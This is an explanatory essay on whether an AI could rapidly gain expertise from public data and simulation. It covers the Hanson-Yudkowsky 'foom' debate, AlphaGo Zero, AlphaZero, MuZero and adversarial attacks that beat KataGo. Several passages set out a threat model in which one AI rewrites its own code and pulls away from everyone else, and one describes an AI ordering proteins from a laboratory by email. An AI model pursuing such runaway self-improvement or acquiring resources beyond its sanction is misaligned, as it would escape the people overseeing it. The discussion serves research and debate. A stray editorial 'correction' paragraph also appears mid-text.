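# Can an AI system become an expert quickly by reading public data and running simulations?

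## The argument and the debate it comes from

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that a sufficiently general system could become an expert in a field within days or weeks, even if nobody had built or trained it for that field. It would read the published work on the subject, work out the rest by running simulations internally, and reach a level that takes human specialists years. Expertise here means reliably choosing good actions in a field, including in unfamiliar situations.

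The answer affects how well people can predict what AI systems will be able to do. If a system can learn molecular biology in two weeks, what it cannot do today is a poor guide to what it will do next month, and the people around it may get little warning. If expertise requires slow and expensive contact with the world, AI systems will acquire it one field at a time, and outsiders will be able to watch it happen.

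The best-known exchange on the subject was between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argued in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints both rounds.

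The stated subject of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was broader than the speed of learning. Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean a fast, local jump in capability, in which one AI rewrites its own code, gets better at rewriting it, and pulls away from everyone else in weeks or hours. Fast learning is one step in that scenario. As Hanson (2011) reconstructed it in *Debating Yudkowsky*, the AI starts out knowing almost nothing and a few weeks later knows more than the rest of the world put together. Whether an AI could learn that fast is a separate question from whether it could rewrite its own code. A system might learn new fields quickly without rewriting its code, and a system that did rewrite its code might still have to wait for experiments to finish.

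### Content or architecture

Hanson thought the disagreement was mainly about what makes a mind powerful. He believed it was mostly content, meaning the detailed knowledge, routines and skills that a system has in a field. Yudkowsky believed it was mostly architecture, the general design by which a system learns and reasons in any field.

Hanson compares a mind to a city. If someone built a new town in the desert with better streets, pipes and subways than New York, few people would move there, because New York's value comes from the many people doing particular things there, and its street plan adds little. Hanson told the Jane Street audience that a mind is likewise good because it holds many useful facts, routines and strategies.

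He listed his reasons a few days later in *Debating Yudkowsky*. Research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and that very broad improvements are rare. "Intelligence" covers nearly every mental task, so he expected progress in it to be especially piecemeal. Older AI researchers told him that most new architectures rearrange old ones. The field's recent successes had come when cheaper hardware let people run existing methods with more computing power, or when a team managed to combine many small contributions. The three great accelerations in human history (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) each seemed to him to come from better ways of spreading innovations. He still gave Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance and thought somebody should be working on it.

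Yudkowsky's main example was the chimpanzee. Human and chimpanzee brains have almost exactly the same areas, though some are larger in humans, and natural selection had little time to build complicated new machinery in the five million years since the two lines split. Yet only humans do science. Chimpanzees have skills that people lack, such as fishing for ants with a branch, but Yudkowsky pointed out that these skills don't put them ahead of humans in any science. He took this as strong evidence that a modest change in design can outweigh an enormous amount of accumulated know-how.

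He also argued that the design must be fairly compact. The human genome is about 750 megabytes, most of which he considered junk, and it has some thirty thousand genes for the whole body. From this and his reading in cognitive science, he guessed that researchers needed perhaps ten more major insights to build a working general intelligence. The genome argument doesn't show how much a brain must learn, though, because genes specify how it grows and learns but don't contain knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or contract law.

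Hanson instead attributed the human advantage over chimpanzees to culture, meaning the ability to pass on insights and accumulate them, and he thought culture does little until a species has enough of it. He doubted that chimpanzees fail at simple human jobs because they lack intelligence, since most animals refuse to take orders, whatever their intelligence. He also expected the rest of humanity to outcompete a group of people who had better-designed brains but were left alone in a forest. Yudkowsky replied with the case of Kanzi, an ape who grew up among human researchers and learned a great deal but did not become a scientist.

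This part of the dispute seems hard to settle because humans acquired their brains and their culture in a single history, and there is no other case in which one came without the other. Yudkowsky himself said that nearly everyone in this area reasons from a sample of one. His supporting arguments are not decisive either. He noted that people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, which might point to a common mechanism. Hanson answered that overall brain chemistry, or the tendency of able people to have children together, could produce the same correlation. Yudkowsky also noted that people make elementary errors of reasoning, and Hanson answered that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and the use of resources.

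The line between architecture and content is also blurry. When Yudkowsky described the brain as running a powerful algorithm, Hanson objected that it runs millions of them, and that he would call a million small pieces of "architecture" content. The workable test is whether something useful in one field also helps in others. Knowing that a certain enzyme fails above a certain temperature helps only in a small part of biology, while knowing to look for causes behind correlations, Yudkowsky's own example of architecture, helps in every field.

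### The quarrel over Cyc

The two men disagreed about a specific project called Cyc. Douglas Lenat had earlier built Eurisko, a 1980s program that Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI in existence. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they have so little knowledge. So he started Cyc, in which people typed in common-sense knowledge by hand, as statements in a logical language. The aim was to give the program enough knowledge to ask questions, read and learn without help.

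Hanson found this reasonable and admired the result, which no other source then matched in size and scope. He expected that any serious AI project would want to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into its own format. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was almost worthless. He proposed replacing every English word in a program with a random string of letters and seeing what the program could still do. He argued that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play exactly as well as before, because its "knight" gets its meaning from how the piece moves. Cyc would keep a little simple mathematics and lose everything else, because the link between its token for "Paris" and the city existed only in the minds of the people reading the screen.

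Hanson reasonably replied that a person would also be unable to hold a conversation if every word they heard and spoke were scrambled, though nobody would conclude that the person had known nothing. He said that conversation is a kind of action, and that a system could be good at it without being good at much else. By 2011, however, he conceded in *Debating Yudkowsky* that Cyc still did not learn fast. He suggested that it might need more content, or that Lenat had chosen the wrong content or format.

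Later events partly supported both men. As Yudkowsky predicted, no leading AI system needed Cyc's hand-written statements. But large language models acquired their broad knowledge by processing a considerable fraction of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. It also fits what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 better than his reputation would suggest. He wrote that a well-designed mind would need some data, though not much, and he expected it to draw first on a few programmer-teachers and then on a "huge pool of e-data". The two men argued the point again in 2017 over AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games.

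### Knowledge waiting for a reader

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky described his AI taking information from the internet and absorbing it quickly because people had stored it in a form the AI could understand without help. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this material the content overhang. The internet holds a vast amount of knowledge that a program cannot use if it cannot understand text. Once a program can read about as well as a person and much faster, all of that material becomes available to it at once, and its knowledge can increase sharply without any further advance in its design.

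Readers of the book soon asked how a machine could learn to read at a human level without already having read most of the internet. It would presumably learn to read by reading, so it would go through the available text while its comprehension was still poor. By the time it read well enough to worry anyone, it would have little left to discover there. Language models did develop in roughly this way. An overhang of this sort is also a one-off gain, because rereading the same text would not repeat it.

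A participant in a later forum discussion gave the most interesting answer, which separated present ability from learning potential. A newborn from a Stone Age band, raised in a loving modern home, would probably become an ordinary adult, while a grown man from the same band would be helpless in an office. The two have about the same potential but very different abilities. Similarly, an early AI system may have read the whole internet and learned rather little, because it could not tell good material from bad or decide what to study next. A successor only somewhat better at those two things might learn far more from the same pages.

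The same writer offered a thought experiment for why the change might be abrupt. Many copies of a bright twelve-year-old, given a thousand subjective years and the whole internet, would probably produce nothing of value to the world. Copies of the same person at nineteen might, because they can divide up the work and notice when a plan is failing. There may be a threshold somewhere between those ages. The writer called parts of this highly speculative and conceded that books of advice on how to learn rarely transform their readers. The distinction between ability and potential seems sound, judging by any classroom, but the threshold remains a conjecture.

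(Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled. It should read: "The distinction between ability and potential is sound, while the threshold remains a conjecture.")

If the distinction holds, a test of what a system knows today cannot establish a firm limit on what it could soon learn. The informative test is one in an unfamiliar domain, meaning a field that nobody specifically trained the system for and that it has seen little or nothing of.

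### Four premises

Neither man laid the argument for rapid expertise out step by step. It rests on four premises:

1. Expertise consists mostly of content that a system can learn.
2. People have already published the content that a field requires, or a system can generate it by simulation.
3. A machine can absorb and generate this content far faster than people can.
4. What a system learns in this way works in the real domain.

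A simulator here is anything that takes a situation and an action and returns what would happen next. Examples include the rules of chess, a physics program, and a firefighter's mental picture of how a fire will spread. It follows from the argument that an AI can become an expert quickly in any field where all four premises hold. If a premise is false for one field, the argument fails there but may still hold for others.

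Hanson accepts the premise that expertise is mostly content, which is close to his own thesis. Yudkowsky qualifies it because he thinks content is useless without the right machinery, as in Cyc. The argument therefore combines Hanson's idea that expertise is a large body of learnable detail with Yudkowsky's idea that a good enough learner can acquire such detail easily.

In 2008, Hanson objected that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights that accumulate among a large community of builders and users. Many of those insights are presumably never written down. Drawing on Lenat, he also argued that the more one knows, the faster one learns, so a newcomer to everything starts slowly. He observed that fast computers had existed for decades without any overwhelming change in economic growth, and said innovation depends much more on having good ideas and trying them out in the right places.

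Yudkowsky answered that those computers had been running spreadsheets, and that nobody had yet run the brain's algorithm at a computer's speed. He also said that the foom scenario "does go out the window" if no design could improve on the brain or run faster than it, and if nothing could produce content more quickly than civilisation already does.

Both of them gave the least attention to the premise that such learning works in the real domain. Kaj Sotala's 2017 paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* addresses an objection that bears directly on this premise. Some critics hold that the world is too complex for extra intelligence to help much beyond a certain point. Small errors in a forecast grow with time, and for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead requires exponentially more measurements. Weather models have this problem. A simulation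 that a machine built from its reading would likewise drift from reality after some number of steps, however intelligent the machine. Sotala accepts that these limits are real but replies that there is no reason to think humans are near them. His reply defends the possibility of superhuman skill but leaves open how many measurements a machine would need to reach it.

### What "quickly" measures

Three different quantities hide in the word "quickly", and a system can be fast by one of them and slow by another.

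Yudkowsky usually described the speed of a foom in elapsed time, as measured by a clock or calendar, but he thought a foom that took two years would support his argument as well as one that took a week. He reached that view by converting time into computer steps. A two-gigahertz processor core performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week, about 10^17 in two years and about 10^19 in a century. He considered the gap between a human week and a human century narrow compared with the range of speeds that computers make possible.

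Computation is the total amount of calculation, however many machines share it. Developers can often finish the same computation sooner by using more machines. A thousand machines working for one day do as much as one machine working for nearly three years, so a system that "learned in a day" may have had an enormous amount of practice. Yudkowsky said on stage that if a machine did what a brain does a million times faster, a subjective year would pass in thirty-one seconds. He said the time since Socrates would pass in about eight hours, but at that rate it would take roughly twenty-one.

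The number of real trials is the number of attempts in the actual domain, each with its actual cost and delay, and it is hard to increase by spending more money. In Yudkowsky's scenario, for example, the AI emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory and receives the finished proteins seventy-two hours later. At a millionfold speed-up, the AI would have more than eight thousand subjective years to think while it waited, but it would then have the result of only one round. The delay is trivial if the first design works, but fifty rounds, each building on the last, would take five months. How far thinking can replace trials is therefore a separate question from how fast the machine thinks, and the answer probably differs a great deal between fields.

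### When practice produces experts

Research on human experts suggests what the answer depends on. Drawing on the work of psychologists, Sotala describes an expert as someone who has built up the right mental representations of a field. Novices deliberate over options and often choose badly because they do not know which facts matter. Experts mostly recognise a situation as one of a familiar kind, so they know what to aim for, what to watch and what to expect next.

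One of his examples, from the psychologist Gary Klein, is a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot for a small fire, and it was oddly quiet. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed just after they left. The real fire was in a basement he had not known existed. He could not explain his order at the time and attributed it to extrasensory perception. But he had detailed expectations of how kitchen fires behave, and this fire differed from them in those three ways.

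People acquire such expectations through practice, but practice helps only when the learner gets feedback. James Shanteau's 1992 list of professions, which Sotala reproduces, suggests that feedback matters a great deal. The professions that perform well include weather forecasters, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, accountants, and judges of livestock, soil and grain. Those that perform badly include clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right, whereas an intelligence analyst gets a different problem each time and may never find out.

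However, the list does not show that feedback is the cause. Nearly every profession on the bad side judges or predicts people, and nearly every one on the good side deals with weather, animals, materials, machines or numbers. Poor feedback might explain the split, or people might be harder to predict.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein drew this distinction in 2009, when they tried to reconcile Kahneman's distrust of expert intuition with Klein's respect for it. According to Sotala, they agreed that skilled intuition requires a field with "high validity", meaning stable relationships between objectively identifiable cues and the events that follow. It also requires prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. They thought that medicine and firefighting have fairly high validity, and that individual stock prices and long-range political events have practically none. Poker and warfare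 are uncertain but still valid, because the best moves reliably raise the chance of success.

The two requirements affect machines differently. Validity is a property of the field, so even a fast learner can't find stable cues where none exist, though a machine that can handle more data may detect cues too faint for people. Sotala also points to amateur "superforecasters" who did well on political questions, so the human record may understate what is predictable. With practice and feedback, a machine has more room to improve its supply, since a good simulator can generate as much of both as its computers allow.

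### How machines get their feedback

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, usually called the agent, observes a situation, chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward, which might be 1 for winning a game and 0 for anything else. Training adjusts the agent so that its choices bring in more reward over time. Since the reward often arrives long after the moves that earned it, many methods also learn a value for each situation, which is an estimate of the reward still to come. A common rule for updating that estimate is V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)], where s is the present situation, s′ is the next one, r is the reward received in between, γ sets how much weight later rewards get, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a game position has a value of 0.5 and the next move leads, without any immediate reward, to a position worth 0.7. With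 γ at 1 and α at 0.1, the first estimate rises to 0.52. Because each correction is small, the method typically takes a very large number of attempts. A simulator lets the agent make those attempts using only computation, instead of through real trials.

A language model learns from text that software has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training imposes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually follows. A probability of one half gives a penalty of one bit, and a probability of one quarter gives two. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across an enormous body of writing. Developers usually follow this with further training on examples of good answers and with reinforcement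 learning. The finished model can also use material that a person gives it, such as a manual, without any change to its weights. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, the feedback in the first stage of training is excellent, because it is immediate and unambiguous for every token. But it measures how well the model predicts what somebody wrote, so the model can learn real regularities from writers who recorded what happened when they tried something, and is also trained to reproduce the mistaken beliefs that writers recorded.

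## Go and chess: learning from rules that are given exactly

Board games avoid that weakness because the rules determine who won, regardless of what anyone has written about how to play. The rules also give a program a simulator that is correct by definition. If a machine can become an expert quickly in any field, it should be able to in board games.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to control more of the board and can capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. There are around 10^172 possible positions. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found rules of thumb good enough to write into a Go program by hand, so programs had to learn the game.

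In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its developers had first trained it to predict the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in October 2017, describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which studied no human games. It started from random play and learned entirely by self-play (playing against itself).

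### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which takes the board and the recent moves as input and produces two outputs. The first, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each point where the player could put a stone and one for passing. The second, v, estimates how the game will end for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

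Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search. During training it ran 1,600 simulations per move, in about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches one the search has not yet evaluated. At every step it chooses the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average of the estimates v that earlier simulations found after that move. U is a bonus proportional to P × √(total tries) / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and total tries counts all moves from that position. The bonus favours moves to which the network gives a high probability and which the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in the averages of the moves that led there.

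The program then counts how often the search tried each move from the actual position. The shares form a second list of probabilities, π, from which it picks its move. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules give the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce this loss function:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong estimate of the result. The middle term penalises the network for giving low probability to moves that the search favoured, and has the same form as the penalty used to train language models. The last term, with c set to 0.0001, discourages very large weights.

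Suppose only two moves are worth considering, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The search tries the first 400 times and the second 1,200 times, so π is 0.25 and 0.75. The middle term is about 1.26, and would fall to its minimum of about 0.56 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. After training on this example, the network will give a slightly higher probability to the second move in similar positions and rate the player's chances slightly lower.

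The search usually picks better moves than the network would pick unaided, so the program can improve by training the network to match the search's choices. As the network improves, the search starts from better guesses and becomes stronger as well. Search raised the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero from 3,055 to 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Without search, its network scored slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

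A program that only imitated its own searches could become consistent and still be wrong, but the final scores prevent this. In the earliest games v is noise, and the only reliable information comes from the rules. The network can first learn to judge positions near the end of a game, where the winner is almost settled. The search can then use those judgements to choose better moves slightly earlier in the game, and the network gradually learns to judge positions closer to the opening.

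### Results in Go, chess and shogi

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained over several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and this network beat a version called AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had first been trained on human games and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

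A comparison within the project gives the best evidence that human games were unnecessary. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict moves in a collection of human games. It played better than the self-play program at first, but the self-play program overtook it within a day, even though the network trained on human games remained better at predicting human moves. The self-play program also learned things in an odd order. After three hours it played greedily to capture stones, as human beginners do, and it later found many of the corner sequences that professionals use. But it learned ladders late, although people learn these long capturing sequences in their first lessons.

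In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took the result as support for his side of the debate with Hanson. Some readers wondered whether the method would work in chess. One was optimistic, while another expected conventional chess programs to win because they examine far more positions per second. DeepMind answered the question within two months by announcing AlphaZero, a more general version of the program.

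A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so AlphaGo Zero could turn each position into eight for training. Chess lacks these symmetries because pawns move only forwards, so AlphaZero did not use them. AlphaZero also estimated the average result instead of the chance of winning, because many chess games are drawn. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each of Go, chess, and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces change sides and can return to the board. The three copies used the same settings except for the amount of random exploration and the schedule for the size of training corrections.

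*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the final account of AlphaZero, reported that the program overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after two. After full training, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo. In Go, after 13 days of training, it won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

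AlphaZero and Stockfish ran on different hardware, so their match did not compare methods alone. AlphaZero evaluated 60,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 60 million, but it ran on four of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips built for neural networks. After an earlier match, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much raw processing power, and that Stockfish might have done about as well with the same amount. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish in 2018 with a tenth of the thinking time, which weakens the hardware objection but does not remove it. The objection matters little for the speed of learning, because AlphaZero became superhuman from scratch in hours, whichever program was better.

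### Ninety lifetimes in three days

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its three-day run. A professional who played five games a day for thirty years would play 54,750. AlphaGo Zero played about 90 such careers' worth of games, or one career every 48 minutes. It learned extremely quickly in elapsed time, but it needed far more games than a person could play. The table applies the same assumption to the other runs. The chess and shogi counts come from the preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017).

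| Run | Elapsed time | Self-play games | Human playing lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | 4.9 million | 90 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | 530 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 800 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 440 |

These short training times required a lot of hardware. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate practice games and 16 newer ones to train the networks. Nine hours on 5,000 chips equals about five years on one. Yudkowsky's post says that AlphaGo Zero "uses 4 TPUs", but it used those to play its matches. Training the network alone took 64 graphics processors and 19 servers, and generating the practice games took more. If a game averages 200 moves and each move takes 0.4 seconds, playing its 4.9 million practice games one after another would take about twelve years. To finish in three days,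 DeepMind must have run about 1,500 games at once.

Counting games is a crude way to compare people with machines. One reader of Yudkowsky's post estimated that all Go players in history had played about five trillion games, which would make AlphaGo Zero about a million times more efficient than humanity. Others objected that people also learn by solving problems, going over finished games and talking to stronger players, so the number of games hardly matters. Counting only one professional's games understates the experience behind human skill, because a professional starts with centuries of other people's discoveries. Counting all five trillion overstates it, because nobody learned anything new from most of them. Still, AlphaGo Zero played so many games that its training would have been impractical if each one had cost money or taken an hour.

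### The argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2017

Yudkowsky emphasised that AlphaGo Zero had discarded all human knowledge of Go, including centuries of corner sequences, tactics and teaching traditions, and had played better as a result. He understood Hanson to be saying that such accumulated knowledge would prevent rapid gains. He also thought that if progress depended on parts from many companies, one laboratory with a simple design should not have got so far ahead. In two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to far surpassing them, without rewriting their own code. Yudkowsky said he would have lost money betting against such speed.

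He conceded that Go is a closed system. The world, he wrote, might contain many "empirical bits" that are very hard to learn, however fast a machine thinks. People would have gathered these bits over centuries, and machines would be unable to absorb them quickly even though people learn them from one another. He challenged anyone who relied on this assumption to write it down and watch for evidence against it.

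Hanson replied that the question was about breadth. Computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was another, and Hanson expected more to come. But programmers solve most real problems by combining many tools with a lot of detail, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. He therefore considered one success with a simple tool weak evidence about whether simple tools would ever be enough for a task as broad as running an economy. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad, arguably including the human brain.

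Yudkowsky was right about Go. Human knowledge of the game was unnecessary, and general improvements in design mattered a great deal. Replacing the older type of network with one from image recognition added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks of earlier versions into one added about 600 more. But AlphaGo Zero still relied on content, which it produced over millions of games and stored in the network's weights, so its success does not show that good design makes content unimportant. It does support the premise that a machine can generate a field's content by simulation, at least where the simulator is exact.

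DeepMind's lead was also temporary. By 2019 other developers had built strong programs on the same principles, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and KataGo, and anyone could download them. KataGo trained far more efficiently than ELF OpenGo, partly because of general improvements and partly because its developer had written in features of Go by hand. Knowledge of the game therefore still saved computation, even though a program could do without it.

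The example of Go doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's challenge, because the game contains no empirical information beyond its rules. Those rules fit on a page and in principle determine the best move in every position, but no such page determines whether a new drug damages the liver. One of his readers observed that nobody can learn facts about China without going there or relying on other people's reports, and that a general AI would have the same problem. But Yudkowsky had a good point about human history. People had the complete rules of Go for centuries and played much worse than AlphaGo Zero did after three days, so the time people took to learn something is a poor guide to how much evidence is needed to learn it.

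Hanson's reply works better as a warning about breadth than as a description of the tool. AlphaZero learned three games with one design, which *Learning to Play* calls the first demonstration that a game program can be both general and strong. However, each copy knew only one game, and training a copy on chess did not help another play Go. All three games also share the same convenient features. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting later on the same post, saw a closer parallel to Yudkowsky's description in the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, where a simple design and a lot of computation outdid more specialised programs. These models are far broader than AlphaZero, which counts against Hanson's scepticism about simple tools. But they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero's achievement was to learn without human data.

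### Why the method suits these games

The most important property of Go is that its rules are exact. A search may look dozens of moves ahead, and each step relies on the one before. If a simulator got each step right 99% of the time, it would get a whole line of fifty moves right only about 60% of the time. Using the real rules avoids these errors. There is also no transfer gap, the drop in performance when something learned in simulation is used in the real domain, because practice games are the same as tournament games. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned its own model of a game's rules, which made the problem considerably harder.

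Each attempt also uses only computation, so AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games without breaking anything, and it could play many of them in parallel.

Every game has a clear result that the program can calculate without asking anyone, while most professions have no comparable way to score work. People often stop a game of Go when both players agree who owns which area, but human scoring isn't well defined if they stop too early. So for training, DeepMind used a stricter scoring system that gives a result for any final position.

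The program can also play against a copy of itself, which is always the right strength. A beginner learns little from losing every game to grandmasters, and soon stops improving if they play only other beginners. In a game with two players and one winner, the program can also reasonably prepare for the best possible opponent, because a move that works against perfect play works against anyone. This reasoning fails when more players take part and can form alliances.

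In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, a reader named Zvi listed other features that make Go easier for an AI to learn. Both players see the whole board, chance plays no part, and the legal moves at each turn form a finite list. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would work on "other structured problems" such as protein folding and the search for new materials. The word "structured" is an important limit, since few practical problems have all of these properties.

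### How trained opponents beat KataGo

Even with all these advantages, self-play left gaps. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversary programs solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not inspect the weights.

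Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, which took about 14% of KataGo's training computation and found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

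This adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo was set to play well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. Yet it loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose.

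KataGo probably failed because it rarely met such positions in self-play. Its opponent was a copy with the same blind spots, so neither side had much reason to build a ring and attack it. In theory, idealised self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training stops far short of that. KataGo was therefore superhuman in ordinary play but incompetent in a small class of unfamiliar positions that amateurs handle easily.

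In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions of this kind. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained it further, and it used a slightly different version of the trick to win 47% of its games against the improved program.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's own method, after more than a year of such training. A new adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo did a very large amount of search. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds, each time training a defender against the latest attacker and then a new attacker against that defender. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the computation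 used to train the defender won 81% of its games at a moderate search setting. The third was a different type of network, in case the weakness came from how KataGo's network processes the board. It also lost to the ring attack, so self-play itself remains a likely cause.

With more search, the final defender from the nine rounds was harder to beat than the original KataGo, and much more training of this kind might make attacks take too much computation. But the new attacks were mostly variations on the same ring, with a different size or a different group of stones inside. Tseng and colleagues point out that people hardly notice the difference between the variations and can easily teach a novice to defend against all of them. KataGo still failed when the shape changed, even after practising against many examples.

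## Video games whose rules must be discovered

AlphaZero's search relied on the exact rules of each game. A firefighter or a chemist has to learn what an action does, by trying it or by watching someone else, before they can rehearse a plan in their head.

Researchers use video games to study whether a machine can learn in the same way without being given the rules. The program sees only the screen, presses buttons and observes the result. To practise by simulation, it must first build a simulator from those observations. Unlike the rules of chess, this learned simulator, often called a world model, can be wrong, but the game still provides an exact score.

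### How MuZero plans without the rules

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, described MuZero, which DeepMind built on AlphaZero's method. MuZero replaces the rules with three learned functions:

1. The representation function, h, turns recent observations into a "hidden state", which is a large array of numbers. In an Atari video game, the observations are the last 32 screen images and the actions that led to them.
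2. The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
3. The prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and estimates which actions are promising and how much reward is still to come.

Suppose the program is playing Ms. Pac-Man and has to choose between left and right. The function h encodes the present situation. For left, g predicts an immediate reward of 10 and a new hidden state, which f estimates to be worth another 50. For right, g predicts no immediate reward, but f gives the new state a value of 70. MuZero multiplies later rewards by 0.997 for each step of delay, so left is worth 10 + 0.997 × 50, or about 59.9, and right is worth about 69.8. The program can then apply g to either new state to look another step ahead, all without making a move in the actual game.

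MuZero searches imagined paths with nearly the same tree search as AlphaZero, using 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It receives a list of legal moves for the actual position, but its search can include illegal moves or continue past the end of the game. It soon learns to give illegal moves a very low probability because they never occur in real games.

To train the functions, MuZero takes a stretch of real play from its memory, encodes the first situation, and applies g five times with the actions it really took. It then compares its predictions at each step k with what happened, and adjusts its weights θ to reduce this loss:

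l = Σₖ [lʳ(u, r) + lᵛ(z, v) + lᵖ(π, p)] + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the real reward u with the predicted reward r. The second compares the value estimate v with z, which in a board game is the final result. In Atari, z is the reward from the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the reward after that. The last two terms, for the action probabilities p and the size of the weights, work as in AlphaGo Zero.

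None of these terms requires the hidden state to resemble the screen or the board, so MuZero's simulator can leave out anything that doesn't affect rewards, values or choices.

In Go, MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero. Its simulator also worked in much deeper searches than it had trained with. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it with searches equivalent to about 0.1 seconds per move and tested it with up to 10 seconds, and it still matched a search that used the real rules. This is surprising because small errors normally multiply over a long line of play. Two features of the design probably help. Mistakes about the board do no harm if they don't change the value or the best move, and the program encodes the actual position again before every real move, which removes errors from the previous search.

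MuZero's median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041%, a record at the time, on the usual scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. But extra planning helped much less than in Go. Scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move, and the program played well even with a single simulation, when it hardly looks ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues presumed this was because the learned model was less accurate in Atari.

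MuZero trained for 12 hours on each Atari game and processed 20 billion frames in that time. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) equates 200 million frames with 38.5 days of continuous play, so 20 billion frames is about ten and a half years. MuZero Reanalyze, a version that repeatedly ran new searches on its old experience, used only 200 million frames per game and reached a median score of 731%. A machine can therefore learn how a game works well enough to plan, but MuZero needed far more real play than a person does.

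### EfficientZero and the two-hour limit

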